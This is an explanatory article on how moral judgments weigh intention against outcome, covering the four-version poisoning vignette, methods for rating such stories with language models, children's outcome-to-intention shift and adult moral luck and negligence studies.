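# Intention and outcome in the moral judgments of language models

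## How stories of accidents and failed attempts separate intention from outcome

When people judge a harmful act, they consider both what the agent meant to do and what happened. To measure how much each counts, moral psychologists use vignettes, short stories in which they vary one or two details and ask readers to judge each version. Researchers have long used such stories to study children, who often judge by results when young and give more weight to intentions later.

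More recently, researchers have given the same kind of story to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models' ratings can look much like people's. Researchers disagree about what this resemblance shows. Part of the disagreement is specific to language models, but much of it is about what the stories measure, whether a person or a model rates them.

### One story told four ways

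Grace and a friend are visiting a chemical plant. Grace gets coffee for them both and puts a white powder into her friend's cup. In some versions of the story she believes the powder is sugar, and in others she believes it is poison. Whatever she believes, the friend is fine if the powder is sugar and dies if it is poison. Pairing each belief with each outcome gives four versions.

| | The powder is sugar; the friend is fine | The powder is poison; the friend dies |
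|---|---|---|
| Grace believes it is sugar | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| Grace believes it is poison | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

*The neural basis of the interaction* (Young, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used this two-by-two design to study how beliefs and consequences contribute to moral judgment. The table's names for the four cells come from *Moral reasoning* (Tsoi and Young, 2018).

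Suppose that one judge goes only by intention and another only by outcome. Both excuse Grace in the neutral act and condemn her for intentional harm, so those stories can't distinguish the two judges. Accidents and failed attempts can, because the first judge condemns only the attempt and the second condemns only the accident. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 adolescents who had a history of institutional care with 22 raised by their own families. The groups did not differ significantly on neutral acts, attempted harm or intentional harm, but the first group found accidents less permissible, a difference that a test without accidents would have missed.

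The mixed cases are also harder for the reader, because in both of them Grace is wrong about the powder. Someone who assumes that she knows what is in the cup will judge the neutral act and the intentional harm correctly but misjudge the other two. A rating that follows the outcome therefore does not show, on its own, whether the reader lost track of Grace's false belief or kept track of it and gave it little weight.

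Researchers keep the four versions of a story as similar as they can. In *The neural basis of belief encoding and integration in moral judgment*, Young and Saxe (2008) built each story from a background that stayed the same across versions, a sentence foreshadowing the outcome (the powder is poison), a sentence giving the agent's belief, and the action with its result. They wrote 48 scenarios, averaging 86 words, and also varied whether the belief or the foreshadowing came first. Each participant saw only one version of each scenario, so nobody could compare versions of the same story.

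### The two effects and their interaction

Let N, A, T and H be the average ratings of the neutral act, the accident, the attempt and the intentional harm, with higher ratings meaning more wrong.

- Intention effect = [(T − N) + (H − A)] / 2. This is the average change in the rating when Grace's intention goes from neutral to harmful.
- Outcome effect = [(A − N) + (H − T)] / 2. This is the average change when the result goes from harmless to harmful.
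- Interaction = (H − A) − (T − N). This is how much more (or less) a harmful intention adds when harm results than when none does.

In an invented example, the ratings on a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong) are 1.2 for the neutral act, 3.0 for the accident, 5.6 for the attempt and 6.4 for the intentional harm. A harmful intention adds 4.4 points when the friend is fine and 3.4 when she dies, which average to an intention effect of 3.9. The death adds 1.8 points when Grace means no harm and 0.8 when she does, which average to an outcome effect of 1.3. The interaction is 3.4 − 4.4 = −1.0.

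A simpler calculation subtracts the accident rating from the attempt rating, which gives 2.6. This equals the intention effect minus the outcome effect (3.9 − 1.3), and the same is true for any four ratings, because N and H cancel out and leave T − A. A positive difference therefore shows that intention outweighs outcome, but not that outcomes have no effect. These invented raters judge Grace 1.8 points more harshly for a death she had no idea she was causing, yet raters who ignored outcomes entirely and gave 1.0, 1.0, 3.6 and 3.6 would produce the same 2.6.

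*Means to an end*, a study of people, used the two mixed cases of the coffee story, attempted harm and accidental harm. Comparing them shows whether intention or outcome weighs more, but measuring the size of each effect also requires the two matched stories. The matched stories are also needed to measure the interaction, which identifies rules that the subtraction misses. Four imaginary judges who use only the ends of the scale illustrate this.

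| The judge condemns Grace if | N | A | T | H | Intention effect | Outcome effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she means harm | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| harm results | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| she means harm and harm results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | +6 |
| she means harm or harm results | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | −6 |

The last two judges have identical intention and outcome effects and a T − A of zero, but one is the most lenient of the four and the other is the harshest.

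Small interactions are harder to interpret with confidence. In the first example, the −1.0 might mean that the result matters less once Grace has tried to poison someone. It might also come from the scale, since an attempt that already scores 5.6 leaves only 1.4 points for the death to add. Human studies disagree about this interaction. Baez and colleagues found a clear one, while Young and Saxe, using a scale with only three points, found effects of both belief and outcome but no significant interaction. Both studies asked how permissible the act was, so lower numbers mean harsher judgments and the signs of the effects are reversed.

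### What "intention" covers in these stories

The word covers several states of mind, and a person can have one without another. A belief is what Grace thinks is true, such as that the powder is poison. A desire is what she wants to happen. An intention is what she has decided to do, and foresight is what she expects to follow from it, whether or not she wants that result. A dentist, for example, foresees pain without wanting or intending it, and a nephew may want his uncle dead but never plan to kill him.

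In the powder story, one sentence changes nearly all of these together. A reader who learns that Grace believes the powder is poison and then stirs it in will conclude that she wants her friend dead and intends to kill her, because the story offers no other reason. Young and Saxe call this factor "belief", while *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, which uses the same coffee story, calls it "intention". Under either name, the intention effect measures the combined effect of all these changes.

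Other stories separate intention from belief. *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* summarises earlier research in which people judged a harm more severely when the agent intended it as a means to a goal than when the agent merely foresaw an equal harm as a side effect. Both agents expect the harm, so belief about the result cannot explain the difference. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether the agent could have avoided it. People rated the act less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was an avoidable means. Claude 2, a language model from 2023, showed a similar pattern.

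Carelessness makes it harder to separate intention from outcome. In *Judging accidental harm*, Margoni and Surian (2021) told participants about Helen, a waitress who accidentally steps on a baby's cradle. She never means any harm, but in some versions she knows the baby is there, and in some she moves carelessly. Those details changed how wrong people found her behaviour. So someone can have a neutral intention without having an innocent state of mind, and some of what the formula counts as an outcome effect may be a suspicion that Grace should have checked the label.

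The outcome can also change what readers think the intention was. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people called a side effect intentional when it harmed the environment but not when it helped. The powder story is less prone to this problem than most, because it states Grace's belief outright. If the story were vaguer, the death could change readers' view of what Grace intended, and they would then not be judging intention and outcome separately, even though the design separates them.

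### Giving the test to a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, since both are plausible continuations. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Ordinary chatbots use models of this kind.

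Base models and chat models need different prompts (the text a researcher gives the model). *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) put questions to its chat models, but gave its base model a text that stopped mid-sentence and took the rating from the continuation. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gets moral verdicts from completions, using openings such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", where the next word might be "justified" or "wrong". It studied seven models in both base and instruction-tuned form, and comparing the two forms can show what the later training changes. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, Knobe's asymmetry emerged mainly after further training towards human preferences.

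For an instruction-tuned model, the prompt usually contains the story, a question and a scale. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which had models rate single words, kept the questions from the human studies and added a request to answer only with the number. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a fuller prompt for simulating human participants, which first describes the person or group to imitate. Each prompt in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) contained one story and one statement about either blame or punishment, and the ratings were averaged across two versions of the scale with the options in different orders. The question also has to match the one in the human study, because adults give outcomes more weight when they judge punishment than when they judge wrongness.

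Models have one practical advantage over people here. A model that starts each prompt afresh carries nothing over from the last one, so a researcher can collect all four ratings of Grace from the same model without one affecting another. (*The psychophysics of affect* also tested the opposite arrangement, in which each prompt repeated all the earlier questions and answers.)

Researchers commonly turn a model's output into a rating in one of two ways. One is to sample many answers and average them. How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to one. At temperature 1 it draws answers in proportion to the model's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. The other way is to read the probabilities directly and use them to weight the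 possible ratings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's probabilities for Grace's attempt are 0.2 for "5", 0.7 for "6" and 0.1 for "7". At temperature 0 the answer is 6. The weighted average is 5.9, which also reflects that "5" is more likely than "7".

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" in this way, and took ten samples at temperature 1 from models whose probabilities it could not obtain. Ten samples are a rough substitute, because an answer with a probability of 0.1 will be missing from about a third of sets of that size.

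Both methods have limits. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) notes that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers from commercial models, and that reading probabilities works better for whole numbers than for decimals, which usually take up several tokens. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the probability of the final digit depends on those steps, so a single reading does not capture the full spread of answers. Some of these models also do not let the user set the temperature. Turning reasoning on or off can also affect the result. In *Sparks of Rationality*, steering models towards anger tended to raise blame and recommended punishment with reasoning on, but with reasoning off the shift could shrink, vanish or reverse in some models.

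### Why repeated answers are not a sample of people

The spread in 200 ratings from one model is noise around that model's judgment, whereas the spread in ratings from 200 people reflects differences between them. The model's ratings may hardly vary at all. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how readers understand words like "only" and "even", found that its model gave the highest possible rating on every "only" trial at temperature 1. On a subset of items, sampled 20 times at each setting, the answers stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer, raising the temperature has little effect.

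The usual statistics can fail when a model's answers vary little or not at all. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5 gave exactly the same response each time. This made it impossible to calculate standardised effect sizes, which divide by the spread of the answers, because the spread was zero. When the answers do vary, treating dependent observations as if they were independent can make the results look more precise than they are. Lin (2025) calls this pseudoreplication in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. For example, a study with 24 stories in four versions each and 20 answers to every version has 1,920 answers, but the sample size is 24 if the claim is about how the model treats stories of that kind. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate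 of the model's ratings of those 24 stories but adds no new stories. Lin recommends averaging the dependent answers first or using statistics that allow for the clustering.

A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), on moral judgments in health care, computed its confidence intervals across models for this or a similar reason. Even this method treats models with similar training as more independent than they are. Some researchers try to add variety with personas. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) ran five models with 200 personas per condition, matched demographically to human raters. Personas may make a model's answers vary more, but the variation still reflects that one model's portrayal of how different people would respond.

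Averaging also assumes that the model stays the same while the researcher collects answers. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that if the distribution of answers shifts over a long collection period, more samples do not necessarily make the average more reliable. Lin therefore asks researchers to record the model version, the date of each query, the temperature and the exact prompts.

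## How children come to judge by intention

### Piaget's broken cups

In 1932 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget published a study in which he told children pairs of stories about damage. In the best-known pair, a well-meaning boy accidentally breaks fifteen cups, and a boy who is up to mischief accidentally breaks one. Piaget asked which boy was naughtier. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) reports that six- and seven-year-olds chose the boy who broke fifteen cups, while older children chose the boy who was up to mischief. Piaget concluded that children first judge an act by its result and only later by its motive. Psychologists call this change the outcome-to-intention shift.

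The story of the broken cups is a poor test of whether children judge by intention, because the two boys differ in both their intentions and the amount of damage they do. A child might give half a point of naughtiness for each broken cup and three points for mischief (the numbers are invented). The well-meaning boy, who broke fifteen cups, would get 7.5 points, and the mischievous boy, who broke one, would get 3.5. She would call the well-meaning boy naughtier and seem to judge by outcome, even though she gives mischief as much weight as six broken cups. If each boy had broken one cup, she would have called the mischievous one naughtier. Her choice shows only that fourteen extra cups outweighed the mischief.

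Both breakages are also accidents. The mischievous boy never meant to break a cup, so he is not like Grace when she believes she is stirring in poison. A child could reasonably treat his mischief as a separate offence. The well-meaning boy knocked the cups over by opening a door, and Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew suggest in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (2016) that children might have blamed him for not opening it more carefully.

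Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s rewrote the stories to separate these factors, and children did better. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt) cites two studies in which children gave intentions more weight when the story stated them outright, and two in which they did so when the intention came after the outcome. Order had a different effect in a 1980 experiment described in *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* (Hilton and Kuhlmeier, 2019), where three-year-olds tended to judge by the first bad thing they heard, whether it was a motive or a result.

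### A question that even adults answer by outcome

Two later experiments seemed to strengthen the evidence for Piaget's claim. Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996) told children aged three to five about an invented pet called a dax, which smiles when someone strokes it and cries when someone hits it. In one story, an accident, a girl tries to stroke her dax but hits it by mistake. In another, a failed attempt, a girl tries to hit her dax but strokes it instead. Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson (2001) told children aged three to seven about a boy who wants to give his friend a puppy but, through a pet shop's mistake, gives him a tarantula. In the matching failed attempt, the boy wants to frighten his friend with a tarantula but gives him a puppy.

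According to figures that Nobes and colleagues take from the two papers, 80.7% of the children in the dax study and 68.7% of those in the tarantula study judged how acceptable the act was by its outcome alone, and no child judged by intention alone. On a scale from 1 (really, really bad) to 5 (really, really good), children in the tarantula study gave the accident an average of 1.79 and the attempt 4.64.

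Their views on punishment were less one-sided, at least in the dax study. On a scale where 0 meant no punishment and 1 meant a little, the averages were about 0.04 for the neutral act, 0.58 for the accident, 0.28 for the attempt and 1.30 for the intentional harm. Those ratings give an outcome effect of 0.78 and an intention effect of 0.48, so outcome mattered more, but intention clearly counted. The tarantula study's averages (0.16, 0.71, 0.19 and 0.80) give an outcome effect of 0.58 and an intention effect of only 0.06. The 0.06 is probably too low, because Helwig and colleagues asked about punishment only when the child had already called the act bad, so a child who called the attempt good was never asked whether to punish it.

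The adults' answers are a reason to distrust the acceptability results altogether. In the tarantula study, 92% of adults judged acceptability by outcome alone, as did 75% in the dax study. Adults in other research judge wrongness mainly by intention, so the question was probably flawed. After the dax accident, the researchers asked, "Is it okay for her to hit the dax?" Someone who thinks the girl is blameless can still answer no, because hitting a dax is not okay. The researchers chose this wording because they also wanted to know whether children object to kinds of act or to the harm that acts cause.

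To find out how much the wording mattered, Nobes and colleagues repeated both studies in Britain with 138 children aged four to eight and 31 adults. Everyone heard four stories about accidents or attempts. The researchers kept the original question for two stories and asked about the agent for the other two, as in "Is Anne good, bad or just okay?" The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the outcome, by condemning the accident or letting off the attempt. The percentages come from adding up the paired answers in the paper.

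| Age | Acceptability, asked about the act | Acceptability, asked about the agent | Punishment, after the question about the act | Punishment, after the question about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 97% | 46% | 56% | 45% |
| 5–6 | 95% | 29% | 58% | 47% |
| 7–8 | 95% | 16% | 45% | 30% |
| Adults | 99% | 12% | 27% | 19% |

When the replication used the original question, which was about the act, it almost exactly reproduced the original results. Those results were therefore reliable, but they revealed little about how people judge agents. When the question was about the agent, even the youngest children followed intention slightly more often than outcome. The share of outcome-based answers to this question also fell steadily with age, a trend the original question had hidden because four-year-olds and adults answered it similarly.

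When rewording the stories, Nobes and colleagues also removed the descriptions of each agent as nasty or nice, which would have given the answer away. These descriptions were also clues to the agent's intention, so removing them should have made it harder to judge by intention and can't explain the result.

### Accidents and attempts, naughtiness and punishment

The original dax and tarantula studies therefore can't show that young children judge agents mainly by outcome. Better evidence that children's judgments really change with age comes from an experiment in which the moral questions were all about the agent. In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard one accident and one attempt. In one pair, a boy throws a ball towards the bin where it belongs and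 breaks a mirror, while another boy throws a ball at the mirror and it lands in the bin. After each story, the children said yes or no when asked whether the boy should be punished and whether he was a bad, naughty boy. The researchers first checked that the child knew what the boy had wanted and what had happened, and discarded answers from children who got this wrong. That removed 28% of the four-year-olds' answers and 2% to 10% at each later age.

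In the first story each child heard, older children condemned accidents much less often than younger ones (a correlation with age of −.40). Condemnation of attempts did not change with age (.03), because about 70% of children at every age already condemned them. In the second story, age made little difference to how often children condemned accidents (−.10) but a large difference to how often they condemned attempts (.43). The stories were the same and only their order differed, but a researcher would conclude from the first stories alone that children learn to excuse accidents, and from the second alone that they learn to condemn attempts. Cushman and colleagues trust the first stories more because no earlier story could have influenced the child's answer. That seems right, but the reversal shows that hearing one story can easily change a child's answer to the next.

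The four-year-olds appear to have considered both intention and outcome. They condemned 59% of accidents and 45% of attempts. A separate group of 20 four-year-olds, who heard a version of the ball story in which intention and outcome matched, condemned 17% of the neutral acts and 90% of the intentional harms. Combining the two groups, a bad outcome raised condemnation by about 44 percentage points and a bad intention by about 30. These estimates are rough because the groups contained different children and the matched stories came from a single scenario.

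Children also answered the two questions differently. Looking only at each child's first answer to the first story, 53% called for punishment after an accident, but 34% called the child who caused it naughty. For attempts, 56% called for punishment and 77% said naughty. Attempts therefore drew 43 percentage points more judgments of naughtiness than accidents did, but only 3 points more calls for punishment. Cushman and colleagues found no such gap between the two questions at age four. It appeared at five and was larger at each age up to eight.

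### Puppets instead of stories

All of these tasks ask a child to follow a spoken story, remember what someone wanted and weigh it against a vivid result. Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin (2018), in *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, relied less on language by acting the events out. Three- and four-year-olds watched a toy duck struggle to open a box with a toy inside. One rabbit tried to help lift the lid but failed, and the duck went without the toy. Another rabbit jumped on the lid to slam it shut, but the duck got the box open anyway. The children then pointed to the rabbit they liked, the one they thought was nicer and the one they thought should get in trouble. They answered each question twice, so a child who always favoured the good intention would score 2 on each question, and a child who guessed would score 1 on average.

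Four-year-olds called the failed helper nicer and wanted the failed hinderer to get in trouble, averaging 1.79 on each question. Three-year-olds scored 1.21 and 1.25, no better than guessing. The researchers suspected that the hinderer's intention was unclear, because he slammed the lid once while the helper tried three times. In a second version he slammed it three times, and a new group of three-year-olds scored 1.58 on each question, reliably above chance. With only 24 three-year-olds in each version, some of that improvement could be luck. The researchers replaced children who pointed to the same puppet for every question (ten or eleven three-year-olds in each version), but they report that the results were essentially the same with those children included.

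In another experiment, the two rabbits had the same intention and only the outcomes differed. Four-year-olds preferred a successful helper to a failed one on all three questions. Three-year-olds called the successful helper nicer but were at chance on the other two questions. Neither age group distinguished a successful hinderer from a failed one on any question. If preschoolers judged mainly by outcome, this should have been the easiest comparison.

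The puppets are an easier test than the mirror or the dax, though, partly because they involve less talking. The failed helper also does no harm; he only leaves the duck no better off than before. A child who prefers him to the rabbit on the lid has to disapprove of an attempt to hinder, but does not have to excuse anyone for causing harm. Four-year-olds in Boston already condemned attempts but had trouble excusing accidents.

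### A new idea of what makes an act wrong

Piaget explained the shift as a change in the child's concept of wrongness. As Cushman and colleagues describe it, he thought that young children consider an act wrong if adults punish it, and that they see punishment follow bad results. Later, by dealing with other children as equals, they learn to consider the other person's point of view, and therefore that person's intentions. On this account, the later concept completely replaces the earlier one. The results do not support complete replacement, because four-year-olds already give some weight to intentions and adults still give some to outcomes.

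Cushman and colleagues accept that children undergo a conceptual change, but they propose two processes that coexist, with neither replacing the other. The first, blaming whoever caused harm, is present early and lasts into adulthood. The second, judging people by what they meant to do, develops gradually between about ages four and eight. Children first use intention to decide who is naughty, and these judgments then limit how much they want to punish.

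In support, Cushman and colleagues calculated how much of the link between age and one judgment disappears once the other judgment is held constant. Changes in judgments of naughtiness accounted for 98% of the fall with age in punishment for accidents, while changes in punishment accounted for only 27% of the fall in judgments of naughtiness. With first stories alone, the figures were 75% and 28%. The effect of question order fits the same pattern. Children who answered the punishment question first wanted to punish 52% of accidents, but those who had just judged naughtiness wanted to punish 30%. Judgments of naughtiness hardly changed with the order (27% and 24%). The percentages accounted for are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers saw each child only once and could not observe which judgment changed first. The effect of question order is more direct evidence.

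This result may not be general. Nobes and colleagues report that in another of their studies, children and adults based punishment more on intention when the punishment question came first, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the two-process account. The two teams used different answer scales and at least some different stories, so it is hard to say which result would hold more widely.

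The account also doesn't easily explain why most four-year-olds condemn a failed attempt, if the process for considering intentions is still developing at that age. Cushman and colleagues suggest that young children react to "bad acts" such as pushing much as they react to bad results. This reaction would lead them to condemn a boy who tries to push someone, but not to excuse a boy who trips and knocks someone over. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that they added the idea after seeing the data, and the earlier evidence they cite for it is mixed. In one study young children mostly thought it acceptable to hit an animal that likes being hit, but in another they mostly thought it wrong to hit a person who can't feel hurt.

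### Understanding minds and holding back a first response

Other researchers think that children's moral concepts hardly change, but that children get better at using them. One skill that may be improving is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. It matters a great deal in the tarantula story, where the boy is as mistaken about the gift box as Grace can be about the powder. Nobes and colleagues cite a study in which one of 16 three-year-olds and 14 of 21 four-year-olds passed a false-belief test that used a misleading box. A child who fails such a test and then condemns the boy is judging him by an intention he did not have.

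Children also judged accidents by outcome when a character's aim went wrong. The girl with the dax knows what she is holding, and the boy with the ball knows where the mirror is, so false beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

The other candidate is inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first response. A child who hears that a boy broke a mirror is inclined to answer "naughty" at once, and has to suppress that answer long enough to consider what the boy was trying to do. Two findings that Nobes and colleagues cite support this. Adults judged more by outcome while they were busy with a demanding second task. Children aged five to eight judged mainly by intention, much as adults do, after training that included an instruction to "not focus too much" on the consequences. A short training can't have given these children a new moral concept, so they must already have had one that they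 were not using. The training study did not include four-year-olds, so it is weaker evidence about them.

Cushman and colleagues accept that children need both abilities but argue that neither explains the gap between judgments of naughtiness and punishment. For both judgments, children must understand what the boy wanted and disregard the broken mirror. If only those general abilities were growing, the two judgments should change together.

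Another possible explanation for the gap does not require children to acquire a new concept. Children may take a question about punishment to be about what a parent would do, and parents often see only the result. When participants gave a punishment answer that followed the outcome, Nobes and colleagues asked whether the parents should tell the agent off if they found out what the agent had tried to do. Four- and five-year-olds switched to an answer based on intention 72% of the time, and adults 93% of the time. If older children are more aware of what parents can't see, this could also explain why the gap grows with age, though none of these studies tested that. As Nobes and colleagues point out, the follow-up question reminds people of the intention just before they answer. They did not ask a matching question that stressed the outcome, so some of the switching may be due to the reminder.

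### Forgotten intentions and suspected carelessness

If children forget or misunderstand what the agent wanted, a reminder should help. In a first follow-up experiment, with 63 children and 12 adults, Nobes and colleagues kept the question about the agent. Just before each judgment, they also asked what the agent had tried to do and whether the result was a mistake, and they corrected any wrong answers. Four- and five-year-olds now rated the accidents as clearly more acceptable than the attempts. Even so, some children of that age gave punishment answers that matched the outcome. When the researchers asked them again what the agent had wanted, about a quarter of the replies were wrong. Some answers that look like judgments by outcome therefore come from mistakes about the story.

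A child may also know that the girl meant to stroke her dax but think she was negligent because she should have held it properly. As with Grace and the unchecked label, that judgment would look like an outcome effect. In a second experiment, with 81 children and 18 adults, Nobes and colleagues kept the reminders and added a sentence and a picture showing that the agent had been careful. For example, the girl "held it very carefully to make sure she didn't hurt it".

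They then compared punishment ratings, made on a scale from 0 to 2, across all three rounds of testing by subtracting the rating for the accident from the rating for the attempt. The difference was 0.33 with only the reworded question, 0.58 with reminders as well, and 0.78 with both reminders and carefulness. The increase from adding reminders was reliable, but the further rise from 0.58 to 0.78 was not statistically significant (p = .107), so it is weak evidence that carefulness has a separate effect. Neither change had a detectable effect on ratings of how good or bad the agent was. The samples also came from different schools, which the researchers list as a limitation.

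Children sometimes said that an agent had been careless right after hearing that the agent had been careful. Four- and five-year-olds gave this answer more than a third of the time, the next age group a third of the time, and adults 10% of the time. Children may assume that accidents result from carelessness even when the story rules it out, but when the researchers asked why an agent did or did not deserve punishment, only about 1% of the reasons mentioned carelessness.

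Earlier findings support the idea more. Hilton and Kuhlmeier describe a study in which three-year-olds blamed people less for accidents that nobody could have foreseen than for deliberate harm, but only six- and seven-year-olds did the same for foreseeable accidents. In another study, three-year-olds judged negligent agents as if they had acted on purpose. Cushman and colleagues object to some of this evidence because the stories varied the cause of the harm as well as the care taken. In one story, a girl drops a puppy either because she is holding it with one hand or because it jumps out of her secure grip. Children who excuse her in the second case may just think that the puppy caused its own fall.

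Forgetting and suspected carelessness explain a good part of the outcome-based judgment in these stories, but they don't explain why it falls with age. In the comparison across the three rounds, reminders and carefulness shifted adults' punishment ratings about as much as children's. The two new experiments included few adults, so Nobes and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference between the ages. Even with every change in place, children's ratings of good and bad were still less intention-based than adults'.

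### The U-shaped account

Experiments suggest that children care about intentions even before preschool age. In one type of puppet show, eight-month-olds reached for a puppet that had tried to help rather than one that had tried to hinder, whether or not the puppets succeeded. They showed no preference between puppets with the same intention. Five-month-olds preferred the helper only when both puppets succeeded. Together with the story experiments, these results form a U-shaped pattern in which babies go by intention, preschoolers by outcome, and older children by intention again.

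Margoni and Surian argue that the apparent dip in judging by intention during the preschool years comes from the tests. Babies show what they prefer by reaching or looking, whereas preschoolers have to answer a question, which requires them to hold back an answer based on the outcome. On this account, children care about intentions throughout, and preschoolers lack only the inhibitory control to express it. Margoni and Surian point to a similar puzzle in research on false beliefs, where babies appear to follow what someone wrongly believes but three-year-olds give the wrong answer when asked. They also find it implausible that a child would develop a way of judging by intention, lose it and then develop another.

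Later puppet experiments with preschoolers used spoken questions. Three-year-olds who had seen the hinderer slam the lid three times based their answers to "who should get in trouble?" on intention. So having to answer a question does not by itself make preschoolers judge by outcome. This supports Margoni and Surian's claim that the ability is already there, but it suggests that children have more trouble following and remembering a story than choosing an answer. Hilton and Kuhlmeier reach a similar view. Children who watch an event can read a person's intention from their movements and tone, while children who hear about it have to infer the intention and keep it in mind.

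The evidence about babies, which forms the left side of the U, is less secure. Reaching for a puppet is not a judgment that another puppet did wrong, and Margoni and Surian say that their argument depends on a generous reading of what the babies are doing. A baby who avoids the puppet that slams the lid might only be reacting to the slamming, which is close to the "bad acts" reaction that Cushman and colleagues propose. Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin also note a failure to replicate the basic finding that babies prefer helpers. If babies do not have an adult concern with intentions, then there is no decline between infancy and preschool, and the concern simply grows with age.

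### A change in weights

Nobes and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the outcome-to-intention shift. In the strong form, which Piaget held, young children judge mainly by outcome, while in the weak form they only give outcomes more weight than adults do. The weak form fits the evidence much better. Older participants judged more by intention than younger ones in every version of the dax and tarantula stories that asked about the agent, but whether outcome or intention had more influence at a given age depended on the task.

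The same child can also judge one agent by intention and another by outcome. In the rewording study, a child who judged one agent by intention was no more likely than others of the same age to judge the next one by intention. An average near the middle therefore came from children who were each inclined both ways, and whose answers depended on the details of the story, rather than from a mix of children who had made the shift and children who had not.

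For this reason, children do not start judging by intention at a single age. They gave intention more weight than outcome at three when puppets repeatedly acted out the intention, at four or five when a researcher reminded them of it, and only at around eight or later when Piaget told them about a child who accidentally broke fifteen cups. Judging by intention may be harder in everyday life than in any of these tests, because the damage is usually visible and nobody tells children what the other child was trying to do.

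## How adults weigh intention, outcome and carelessness

How much weight adults give a bad outcome depends on the question they are asked. In one story from a 2008 study by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class and either burns her partner's hand or does not. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) reports that people who read that Jenny had accidentally burned the hand gave her substantially more blame and punishment than people who read that she had not. They did not rate her action as more wrong or less permissible.

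### Cushman's two processes

Cushman explains this difference with two processes, which he and his colleagues later used to explain children's judgments too. One process evaluates the agent's state of mind, and the other evaluates the harm she caused. Adults' judgments of wrongness and permissibility come mainly from the first, while their judgments of blame and punishment draw on both. The two processes conflict when the harm is accidental, so people give Jenny some blame for an act they do not call wrong.

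If the account is right, people show no single outcome effect to compare a model with. A model would resemble people if it raised its blame ratings after an accident without changing its wrongness ratings, but not if it raised both equally.

### The driver and the leaf pile

A story that Martin and Cushman published in 2016 produced an even larger effect. Cynthia is driving home with her two brothers when they see a huge pile of leaves at the side of the road. The younger brother asks her to drive through it. She does and feels two bumps. In one ending she has run over some large sticks, and in the other she has killed two children who were hiding in the leaves. Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, report that 85% of people who read about the sticks gave Cynthia no punishment, while 94% of those who read about the children wanted her punished, on average with one to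 three years in prison.

Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like Cynthia's, where people judge someone differently because of something outside their control. On the two-process account, people judge her differently because she caused two deaths in one ending and no harm in the other.

Judgments of negligence could also produce these ratings. The story leaves out how fast Cynthia was going and whether children often play in leaves on that road. Someone who reads about the sticks has little reason to wonder about this, but someone who reads about the children may well think she should have realised a child could be in the leaves. That reader is judging Cynthia for negligence. This is partly a judgment about her mind, but it looks like an effect of the outcome, as it does with Grace and the unchecked label.

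To test this, Nobes and Martin wrote versions of the story that supplied the missing information. In the first, another car swerves towards Cynthia and she can't avoid the leaves. In the second, she forgets that children in the area often play in leaf piles, and in the third, she knows this and drives in anyway. They also kept the original, which lacks this information. Each of 343 participants read one version with one ending and rated Cynthia's punishment, blameworthiness and negligence from 0 to 10.

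Readers of the original story and readers who were told that she had forgotten about the children judged her about equally negligent. When a story does not say how careful someone was, people do not seem to assume that the person was careful.

A mediation analysis of the ratings also estimates how much of the outcome effect could come from perceived carelessness. On average, participants rated Cynthia 1.47 points more negligent when the children died. With the other ratings and the ending held constant, each extra point of negligence went with 0.53 more points of blame. Multiplying the two gives 0.78 points of extra blame through negligence, out of a total outcome effect of 0.94 points. The direct effect, which remains after allowing for ratings of negligence, causation and intention, was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

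Perceived negligence accounts for nearly all of the small effect of outcome on blame, but only about an eighth of the large effect on punishment. Participants rated punishment on a scale where 6 meant a year in jail and 10 meant more than ten years. Each additional point of perceived negligence was associated with 0.44 more points of punishment, so the bad outcome added about 0.64 points through negligence. Its total effect was 5.35 points, of which 4.54 were direct.

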